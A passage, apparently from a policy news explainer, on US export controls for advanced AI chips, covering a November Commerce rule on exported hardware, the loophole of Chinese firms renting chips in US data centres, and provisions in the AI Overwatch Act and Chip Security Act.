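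The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes that bill as clarifying that export law covers some foreign use of computers located in the United States. The November rule instead applies to hardware that suppliers export or transfer abroad, so it appears not to cover a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia.

Congress may settle part of the question through the defence bill. Lawmakers cleared the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act for the bill, and the AI Overwatch Act includes provisions against Chinese AI companies remotely using advanced chips in overseas data centres. Nvidia says it supports giving the November rule explicit authority in law. Commerce is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027 and could still change it.
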